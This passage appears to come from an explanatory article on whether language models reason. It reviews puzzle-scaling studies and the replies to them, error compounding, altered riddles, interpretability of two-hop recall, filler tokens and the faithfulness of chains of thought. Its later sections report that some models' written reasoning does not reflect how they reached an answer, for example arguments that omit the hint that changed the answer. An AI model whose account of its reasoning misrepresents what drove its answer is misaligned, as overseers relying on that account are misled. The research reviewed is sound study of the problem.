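In June 2025, an Apple team that included several of the same people tried changing the size of a problem instead. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose rules stay the same at any size:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a halfway stop. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never go on top of a smaller one.
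- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a line have to swap sides by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of each stack.

A simulator checked every move. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with V3, an ordinary LLM built on the same network. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model usually had 25 attempts at each size.

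On small puzzles, the ordinary LLMs did as well as or better than the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored close to zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Close to the size where they began to fail, they wrote shorter ones, even though most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a sign of a basic limit on how far such models can scale up their reasoning.

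The researchers also put the solution method for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping into the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This surprised the researchers, because finding a method should take much more work than following one.

Solution length also doesn't explain the differences between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. But it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, going wrong at around the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. If models retrieve solutions by resemblance to problems they were trained on, they should do worse on such unfamiliar puzzles.

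Another explanation is that a solver that knows the simple rule for Tower of Hanoi can find every next move without searching, while in River Crossing it has to work out who can safely travel with whom. Shojaee and colleagues reply that an 11-move crossing has far fewer possible routes than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi. That is true, but the number of routes matters only to a solver that doesn't know the rule, and they also say that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data.

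### Impossible crossings and a joke

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came out within days and credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its criticisms was clearly right. The Apple team had marked models as failing when they didn't solve River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which is impossible. The team later dropped those cases, but this made little difference to the conclusion because the models were mostly failing from three pairs onwards.

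Critics also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for 15 disks takes some 330,000 tokens, five times the limit. The longest solution that fits is the one for 12 disks, at about 41,000 tokens, since 13 disks take about 82,000. The Apple team therefore removed everything above 12 disks. But most models failed by nine disks, where the list of moves takes only about 5,000 tokens.

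In the revised version, Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that the models chose to stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain an incomplete list of moves, but not a wrong move near the beginning. With eight disks, the models typically made their first error around move 40 of 255.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the attempts were correct. He admits that he ran too few trials to draw firm conclusions. Even more trials couldn't show whether the models reasoned or recalled the program, because it is a standard exercise in programming textbooks.

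After the reply went viral, The Decoder reported that Lawsen considered it a joke filled with errors, and Kellogg (2025) quotes him as saying he had intended "obvious satire". One error was that the first version said it allowed five tokens per move, but its formula used ten. Marcus, a longtime critic of LLMs, concluded in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that people who cited the reply as a refutation didn't have the facts on their side. He was right about the paper as a whole, but some of the crossing puzzles still had no solution.

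Lawrence Chan of METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, made a more careful case in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. He calls it a classic blunder to ignore mundane explanations for a test result in favor of the fancy hypothesis being tested. He thinks the shorter chains may reflect good judgment, because writing out thousands of moves by hand is a poor way to solve the puzzle. He also asks why anyone should judge an LLM without its usual tools, since one that can run code solves the puzzle easily.

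The Apple team answered that a teacher who makes students integrate by hand in an exam already knows that software can do it, and wants to find out what the students understand. That answer is fair if the question is what the network can do by itself, but Chan's question is better for someone who wants to know whether a product will get a job done.

Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, was puzzled that anyone had expected the solution method to help, because the method for Tower of Hanoi appears many times in the training data and the models already knew it. The Apple team points out that the result was the same for Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But if the models failed because they couldn't carry out a long list of steps without a mistake, being told the method wouldn't have helped in either puzzle.

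### How small errors add up

Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks needs at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. If a solver gets each move right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, the chance of a flawless solution is

$$P = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
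| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 4% |

A solver that makes one mistake in 10,000 moves will usually complete the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but almost never with 15, even though its error rate per move is the same.

DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, it would solve the seven-disk puzzle about 43% of the time and the nine-disk puzzle about 3% of the time. In 25 attempts, a 3% success rate could easily produce no successes, and R1's score did collapse at nine disks. A small, steady error rate per move can therefore cause a sudden collapse in the score.

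Independent mistakes at a constant rate don't fully explain these results, however. They would make the first mistake come after about the same number of moves in any large puzzle, but Shojaee and colleagues report first mistakes at around move 40 with eight disks, around move 100 with ten, and before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate also doesn't explain why the chains of thought get shorter. Random token choice doesn't fully explain the mistakes either, since R1 collapsed one disk earlier when the researchers made it always pick the most likely token.

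Failing a very long puzzle is weak evidence that a model lacks understanding. Someone who understands Tower of Hanoi perfectly would probably make a mistake somewhere in 32,767 moves. A flawless solution doesn't prove understanding either, because a few lines of code can produce one. Better evidence would be whether a model makes more mistakes per move as the puzzle grows, and whether it notices them.

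*LEAD* (March 2026), a study of Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, includes a set-up that could help answer this. The model gets the solution method and the current position, and has to write one move and the new position. A model that does this almost perfectly but fails to write the whole solution can apply the rule but loses track of the position over many moves.

The mistakes matter in practice, whatever causes them. R1 makes about one wrong move in 150, which is far too many for a long job that nobody checks. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab got results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call that reasoning.

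### When researchers know the training data

When a commercial model solves an altered problem, it may have seen something similar in training, and outsiders cannot check. Researchers at Arizona State University avoided this difficulty by training their own models from scratch. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes an artificial environment in which they controlled everything the models learned and could then test them on problems that differed from the training data by measured amounts.

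"Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?" describes tests that varied the task, length and format of the problems. Suppose a model has learned to reverse a word and to move each letter one place along the alphabet. A new task might combine the two in a way it has never seen. A change of length might mean a longer word or more operations, and a change of format might mean wording the same request differently. The models' chains of thought worked on problems like those in training but broke down beyond them, which is why the paper calls such reasoning a mirage.

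This is good evidence that a network can learn to write convincing steps without learning a method that works more widely, but it is weaker evidence about commercial models. Training a small model on one narrow family of problems puts little pressure on it to learn anything more general. Commercial models are trained on a vast range of problems, and a general method may be the most efficient way to handle them all. Most of what people ask these models is also closer to their training data than the researchers' hardest tests were to the small model's.

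Success on unfamiliar problems can also mislead. Mitchell's study of shortcuts in visual analogy puzzles used a test that its designers had built carefully to measure reasoning. If a shortcut still works on the altered problems, a model that relies on it will keep its score. A score that holds up is much better evidence of reasoning when researchers have also checked how the model reached its answers, or have altered the problems so that the likely shortcuts no longer work.

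### Riddles with the trick removed

Riddles suit this kind of test because removing the trick makes the familiar answer wrong. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no special explanation.

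In this June 2026 study, nine models answered each question ten times. They got 85% of the real riddles right but only 51% of the altered ones. The 100 people tested at Princeton did better on the altered riddles, getting 81% of them right and 51% of the real ones. Around nine in ten of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

The researchers then gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models that could reproduce more riddles also solved more of them. But the better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong. This would be expected if the models were often retrieving an answer that no longer fitted the question.

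But memorizing a riddle doesn't necessarily make a model give the old answer when the riddle is altered. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 98% on the original riddles to 35% on the altered ones, and GPT-5.4's fell from 86% to 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 96% to 86%, although it could reproduce 43% of the originals almost verbatim, the same share as Claude.

None of the nine models was in its reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the study measured how the models do without a chain of thought. The obvious next step is to repeat it with one. Some of the altered riddles are also odd questions. The answer to "What do you call a fly with wings?" is "a fly", and someone who is asked that may suspect a joke. Most people still coped, so the oddness can't account for the whole difference.

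Newer models have done well on SimpleBench, another set of trick questions. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions on everyday reasoning, on which nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. Its website used to state that people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but the team has since crossed that out. Nine people are too few for a two-point difference to mean much. But the best models no longer score far below ordinary people on trick questions, as they did when the team designed the test.

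### Right once and right every time

An average score can also hide that a model answers the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in 18 models, including the strongest public ones, in *Humanity's First Exam*. The exam, which Google researchers published on 24 November 2026, has 544 very easy questions. In one, the model is shown some coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

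The questions come in families of four, each with one original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try and solved at least one question in every family. But when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently across a family, they averaged only 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. The weakest model scored 18.6%, although it too could solve nearly every family some of the time.

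For the best models, most of this gap follows from the same multiplication as in Tower of Hanoi. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four questions in a row right with a probability of

$$0.97^4 \approx 0.89$$

so a consistent score in the high eighties is about what one would expect. The models didn't need to have any special weakness for variations to get such a score. The gap still matters to anyone who wants to rely on a model. At 97% per step, a job with 20 steps would succeed only 54% of the time, unless something caught the errors.

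The exam measures reasoning less than its name suggests. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model that can't see whether a mug is steaming will miscount the steaming mugs however well it reasons. The scores also don't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam does show that the best models of November 2026 still made occasional mistakes on questions that most people find easy.

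### The missing rerun

The worst failures on altered problems therefore come from models of 2024 and early 2025, from small models, or from newer models without a chain of thought. There is less evidence about current reasoning models, and it is much less damning. They still make mistakes, and irrelevant details may still mislead some of them, but nobody seems to have shown a collapse like the one that earlier models suffered on Apple's puzzles.

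Nobody seems to have shown that the collapse is gone, either. Bubeck gave no published data for his statement that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, though he told Quanta Magazine that "it would be interesting to revisit those results". There doesn't seem to be a public rerun of Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or any later model. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) comes closest. It used nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, and still reports a sharp collapse once a puzzle needs more steps than a model can keep track of. But the models it tested include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also in Apple's study, and GPT-5 Pro, which is older than GPT-5.5, so it doesn't contradict Bubeck.

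Rerunning Apple's four puzzles would be useful but not decisive, because they have been famous since June 2025 and companies could have trained on them, deliberately or not. A better test would pair an unpublished puzzle with a familiar one that has the same number of moves and about as many choices at each move. The models would work without tools and with ample room to write, and people would try the shorter versions for comparison. Researchers would first measure the models' error rate on the short versions, then use it to predict their results on the long ones.

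If GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 did as well on the new puzzle as on the familiar one, and kept to the predicted curve over hundreds of moves, it would be very hard to argue that the model was only matching the problem to examples. If the model kept to the curve on the familiar puzzle but fell far below it on the new one, the result would strongly support Kambhampati's idea of an inference horizon, and Bubeck would have been wrong. If it fell below the curve on both, the cause would more likely be difficulty keeping track of a long calculation than a lack of examples.

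## What happens inside a model, and whether its written steps produce the answer

Besides altering a problem, researchers can read a model's internal activity while it works on a question, change part of that activity, and see how the answer is affected. They can also change a line in its written chain of thought and see whether the answer changes.

### The step between Dallas and Austin

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and makes it answer without a chain of thought. To reach Austin by reasoning, the model has to find that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, the bridge entity. But the model might also reach Austin without using Texas, because "Dallas" and "Austin" appear together in a lot of text.

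In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined whether Claude 3.5 Haiku internally represents Texas when it names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku is a small model that Anthropic, their employer, released in October 2024. A single artificial neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things, so they trained a substitute network with 30 million units called features. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many match a recognizable idea, such as Texas or capital cities. The researchers then traced which features strengthened which others as the model produced its answer. The Dallas features strengthened the Texas features, which, together with the features for capitals, strengthened those that make the model write "Austin".

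The map described the substitute, so they checked it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it wrote something that wasn't a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

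The prompt still said Dallas, so a remembered link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. Some part of the network took in a state and produced its capital, even when the state had nothing to do with the prompt. That is multi-step reasoning, though a very modest example. It isn't unique to Claude, since *ADAG* (2026) cites very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

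The same method also revealed planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and changing them at that point changed how the line was likely to end. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words like this in about half the poems they examined.

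They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas. Their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples show that a model can work this way but not how often it does.

### Shortcuts past the middle step

The January 2026 survey by Pan and colleagues suggests that models often skip the intermediate step. In one study it describes, the network formed an internal representation of the bridge entity, the item connecting the first and last, when it took two steps, but not when the first and last items had a strong direct link. Performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed such links. In another study, models doing arithmetic without written steps treated operations as if order never mattered, so that 7 − 3 was the same as 3 − 7. They did well on problems with a fixed layout, but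 their accuracy collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used invented facts to rule out shortcuts. Researchers taught these facts to several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, and asked questions that required combining them. Without writing out any steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. No text could have contained that combination, so those successes must have involved an internal step. The failures are harder to interpret, because models may not be able to use facts learned in a little extra training as well as facts they met throughout pre-training.

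Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, therefore used real facts in combinations that hardly anyone would write. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Technetium is number 43, so the year is 1943 and the answer is George de Hevesy. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to reply immediately, and the percentages they got right were:

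| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

Every model scored at or near chance on four hops. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because Google doesn't let users switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by writing the start of the model's reply and marking the answer wrong if any reasoning came back, but the model may still have done a little hidden reasoning.

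Even so, the improvement since GPT-4 is large. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao guessed that models would keep struggling to combine facts without writing out the steps. As a test, he proposed adding the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Euler died, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got this right 128 times out of 128.

### Why writing things down helps

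A transformer, the kind of network behind an LLM, has a fixed number of layers, and each hop uses some of them, so the network can take only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to produce output. Some of the failures that Pan and colleagues describe are consistent with this limit. The network identified the bridge entity only after the layers that could have used it, and the researchers could correct many of these errors by copying the activity back to an earlier layer. A model can get around the limit by writing down the intermediate result, which then enters again at the first layer as part of the text.

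This explains why a model can go further by writing, but not how it learns to write the right thing. Its training text contains only a tiny fraction of the arguments people might need. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, October 2026) proposes that this learning depends on how much of the preceding text each new step requires.

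Running parity is a simple illustration. A model reads a string of zeros and ones and has to say whether the number of ones is even or odd. With 20 digits there are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible strings. Going by resemblance is hopeless here, because changing any single digit flips the answer, so the strings most similar to a given one all have the opposite answer. But suppose the model writes "even" or "odd" after each digit, for the ones so far. Each new word then depends only on the previous word and the new digit, and there are just four transitions to learn:

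- even, then 0, gives even
- even, then 1, gives odd
- odd, then 0, gives odd
- odd, then 1, gives even

The string 0101 contains all four transitions. A model that has learned them can chain them together to handle any of the million strings, including ones unlike anything in its training data.

Nadgir and colleagues generalise this. Suppose the last $c$ tokens are enough to determine which tokens may come next. Draw a point for every possible run of $c$ tokens, and an arrow from one run to another wherever adding a permitted token leads from the first to the second. Mathematicians call this a de Bruijn graph. A complete chain of thought is a path along the arrows from a starting point to an answer, and training covers a path if every arrow on it appears in at least one training example. If the arrows never form a loop, and the examples are paths drawn uniformly at random, then

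$$P_\epsilon \le \frac{|E|}{\epsilon}$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of arrows, and $P_\epsilon$ is the expected number of examples needed to cover all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the paths. The reason is roughly that an arrow that many random examples miss must be rare, so few paths include it.

The parity transitions form loops, but numbering the positions removes them. The first digit then has two transitions and each of the other 19 has four, for a total of 78. Covering 95% of the million strings takes at most 78 / 0.05 = 1,560 examples on average, or about 0.15% of the strings.

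The researchers prove two more theorems about a family of graphs they constructed. As the vocabulary grows, the ratio of arrows to paths approaches zero, and every arrow appears in a path of at most $2c + 1$ steps, however long the longest path is. Short examples can therefore contain every step of a much longer argument. But if each step depends on most of what came before, nearly every chain contains transitions that no other chain does. Training can't cover them, so the model has to rely on recognizing similar ones.

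### Equations with and without the working

When Nadgir and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial graphs, the number of examples needed grew in line with the number of arrows in the graph. Training on as little as a hundred-billionth of the possible paths was enough for some models to learn over 95% of them. But when the researchers relabelled the tokens by position, which hid the underlying structure without changing it, the models needed far more examples. They learned the transitions in the text but not the simpler pattern beneath them.

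The researchers also ran a test closer to real use, training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on 50,000 equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version learned to list only the operations, such as subtracting 10 from both sides and then dividing both sides by −4. Another also wrote the new equation after each operation. The version that wrote the equations got 97.3% right, the version that listed only operations got 58.7%, and a third version, trained to answer with no working, got 56.4%. Listing the operations alone therefore raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, even though the list looks like reasoning to a reader.

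On questions about who in a story believes what, a model that kept a record of each character's beliefs scored 87%, while one that only retold the story and the changes in it scored 44%. The retelling was not much shorter, so length doesn't explain the difference.

Experiments on these models also offer one answer to the cafeteria question of whether changing the written 3 to a 5 would change the final 9 to 11. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, the models that wrote an equation after every step usually went on to solve the inserted one, so they were using the written steps. Relying on those steps also made them easier to mislead. When the researchers replaced about a fifth of the operations with random ones, which the model then had to undo, the version that wrote every equation gave 333 correct answers, while the version that listed only operations gave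 473.

Larger models seem to keep a surprising amount of their accuracy when they can see only the latest part of their reasoning. Nadgir and colleagues let Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B see only the question and the most recent part of their own chain of reasoning, about a tenth of its usual length. Both models kept roughly 90% of their normal accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 80% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On hard science questions, the smaller model kept 65% and the larger one 80%. This shows that the models can continue from a short stretch of text, but they may normally use more of it.

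The theory has a larger gap for anyone interested in leaps. It covers whether a model has learned which steps are permitted, but offers little guidance on which permitted step is worth taking. A long path of familiar arrows may be entirely new, and may even join ideas that nobody had joined before, so the theory leaves plenty of room for recombination. But a new concept would need an arrow that appears in no training example, and the theorems don't explain where that arrow could come from.

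### Dots in place of steps

A written step records a result that the network can read and gives the network another round of computing. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) separated these two benefits in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by replacing the steps with dots.

Researchers trained a tiny network, with 34 million weights, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The network had to decide whether a list of two-digit codes contained three whose first digits add up to a multiple of ten and whose second digits do too. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. Networks that had to answer immediately failed, even with five times as much training. Accuracy reached 100% when a row of dots came before the answer.

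The dots helped because the work splits into independent parts. The network can add up a different pair of codes at each dot, then look for a third code that completes each pair. It learned to do this only from worked chains laid out in the same parallel way, not from chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Dots can't replace written steps in general, because a dot carries no result back to the first layer. Adding dots lets the network do more computations in parallel, but not more steps in a row.

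At the time this was a curiosity, because commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from dots. Newer models do benefit from filler. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics questions without writing out any working. Its score rose from 45% to 51% when he put meaningless filler, such as a row of numbers, before the answer. His figures for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro on the Nobel-style questions also include such filler. Without it, Gemini's score on two-hop questions would have been 46% instead of 60%.

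*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, July 2026) found the effect in two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion weights) and Kimi K2 (a trillion). Neither had any special training for it. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's score from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, rose from 31% to 46% with its normal reasoning switched off. However, the similarly large Qwen 3 480B gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

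Because the models are open, Brauer and colleagues could examine their internal activity at the dots. They converted the activity at each position into the number it most resembled. When the question was to add the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten (74) and carbon (6), the first number tended to show up at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still there but the sum was missing, so the failure was in the addition.

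The researchers then copied the activity at the dots from one question into another that differed only in the fact to be recalled. The answer to the first question rose from about 96th to 11th on the model's list of likely answers to the second, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time. So the activity at the dots affected the answer, but other things did too.

A reader sees only a row of dots while the network computes 74, 6 and 80. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps normally, each intermediate value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it, so in that case the written steps matched the computation.

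*State over Tokens* (2025) suggests thinking of a chain of thought as a store for the current state of a computation, whether or not it also reads as an explanation in English. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports a test of this idea on tasks such as multiplying long numbers. Deleting everything from the chains except numbers and symbols made little difference, as one would expect if the model relies on the intermediate results rather than the words around them.

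### Logs from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group tested chains of thought that were wrong as well as superfluous. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks of about 380 million weights from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They used the log of A*, a standard search algorithm, as the chain of thought. The log lists each square the algorithm considers, with the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left. A program can check every entry in such a log, but it can't check every step in pages of English.

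Some networks learned from mazes paired with their own logs. Others learned from the same mazes with the logs shuffled, so that each maze came with the log of a different one. The correct route was always there at the end. Each network had 500,000 examples, and the percentages of mazes solved were:

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No log | Correct log | Another maze's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | Corridors | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
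| Corridors | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Scattered walls | Scattered walls | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Scattered walls | Caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |

The networks trained on shuffled logs never wrote a valid log for the maze they were given, yet they mostly did better than the networks trained on correct logs. The networks trained on correct logs also sometimes found the right route after writing an invalid log, 2% of the time in mazes made of corridors and 19% in mazes with scattered walls.

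Reinforcement learning could widen the gap. The researchers rewarded the scattered-walls network only for correct routes, as DeepSeek's method does. Its accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct routes that came after a valid log fell from 81% to 43%. In the corridor network, that share rose slightly. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write chains of thought that reflect what they are doing.

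This result is striking but easy to overinterpret. The networks with correct logs and the networks with shuffled logs are different networks, so even if the second group can reach answers without relying on their logs, that doesn't show that the first group ignores theirs. The 98% figure is also very good given how strict the validity test was, since a single wrong entry in a log thousands of tokens long made the whole log invalid.

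A shuffled log may also help in the same way the dots do. Networks with no log solved only 10% of the corridor mazes, so the extra tokens clearly helped, whatever their content. The experiment shows that a chain of thought can help without making sense. The equation experiment is still good evidence that some chains help because they make sense. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they trained Qwen3 8B, a general-purpose model, on the mazes, but that model is still very different from the models that prove theorems.

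### Steps that change nothing

To find out which steps matter in ordinary chains of thought, researchers have to disturb them one at a time. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, of Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, did this with open reasoning models. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, cut the chain off right after it and made the model answer. They then measured how much its confidence in its original answer differed from when the step was intact. They did this once with all the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, and averaged the two effects, ignoring their signs:

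$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{changed}}|\right)$$

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, which means it moves the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point on average. The latest version of their study includes models from 2026 and models with up to 1.1 trillion weights. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models tended to have fewer decorative steps.

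Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the researchers put errors into the earlier lines, and the model still gave the wrong answer right after a correct check. The model kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and showed it the rest, but accuracy dropped quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead.

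But a step that is redundant in a finished solution can still have been useful in reaching it. Suppose a model tries to factor an expression, sees that it won't factor, and then finds a substitution that works. Deleting the failed attempt afterwards wouldn't harm the solution, but the model might never have tried the substitution without it. The score misses this because it depends on the model's immediate answer, not on what the model would have written next. It also misses the value of a check that finds no error, which might have changed the answer if there had been one.

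An essential step can also score near zero because it comes early in a long solution, when the model may be unable to give the right answer yet, whether or not the step is intact. Changing the step then barely moves the model's confidence, even if everything later depends on it. Zhao and colleagues do find that later steps tend to score higher. They describe their method as approximate and warn that it may miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

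One of their experiments partly addresses these objections. They removed the lower-scoring half of the steps from 300 chains and trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B to write in this shorter way. On new competition problems, it used an average of 488 tokens instead of 732 and still got 88% right. (The abstract calls this a 66% reduction, but about two thirds of the tokens remained.) The model had to write these solutions itself, so it evidently didn't need a third of the text on problems of that difficulty. It might not be able to cut as much on harder problems, where it has to work through many failed attempts.

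The researchers could also influence whether a model used a step. They compared the internal activity on high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then shifted the activity on an unused step towards the high-scoring pattern. Where a model had not used its own correct check and had answered wrongly, this corrected up to 51% of the answers. Whether a model uses a step therefore depends on activity inside the network, and the step's wording alone isn't enough to tell.

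### Right answers after unreliable working

In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that calling a model's intermediate tokens "thoughts" or "reasoning traces" gives people false confidence and leads researchers to pursue the wrong questions. They describe an experiment in which people who couldn't check an answer themselves saw it either alone or with the model's chain of thought or a summary. Those who saw the chain of thought or summary were more likely to accept the answer, including when it was wrong.

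They advise checking the solution rather than judging it by the text that precedes it. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on their more doubtful claims. One such claim is that an "aha" in a chain can't mark a sudden change inside the model, because the only difference at the next prediction is one extra token. But the network can also draw on its activity at all the earlier positions, as it does with the dots. Something could have changed there before the model wrote "aha", and it would take experiments to find out whether it had.

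The evidence counts against Bubeck's view that anyone can see a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought. Pan and colleagues describe models that changed their answer because of a hint or the order of the options, then wrote a plausible argument that mentioned neither. The evidence also counts against the view that nothing like reasoning is going on. A network that answers Sacramento when California replaces Texas is using an intermediate result, and so is one that goes on to solve whatever equation appears in the text. Depending on the case, the intermediate result may be in the text, in the network or in both, and how often a shortcut produces the answer instead also varies.

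Nearly all of this evidence comes from open or older models, and every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that findings from smaller open models may not apply to the newest models.

An answer can be correct even when the steps written before it are wrong. A route through a maze is correct if it avoids every wall and ends at the exit, even if the preceding steps describe a different maze, and a proof that passes a checker is valid whatever the model wrote before it. Mitchell's concern about answers that nobody can easily check remains. If someone asks a model whether to sign a contract, a persuasive chain of thought is weak evidence that the answer is right, and it is often the only evidence available.

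## One leap examined: the unit distance proof of May 2026

The unit distance problem is a good case for judging the size of a leap, because nine mathematicians who studied the solution also wrote about why people had missed it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had settled the problem. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a shorter version of the proof and the mathematicians' separate reflections on it. In October 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn a claim about other Erdős problems, but this time outside experts checked the proof before the announcement. There is now also a formal proof in Lean, *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*.

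### Dots an inch apart

Suppose you want to draw nine dots on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly an inch apart. In this example from Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, a straight line gives eight such pairs and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how fast the largest possible number of pairs grows as the number of dots, $n$, becomes very large.

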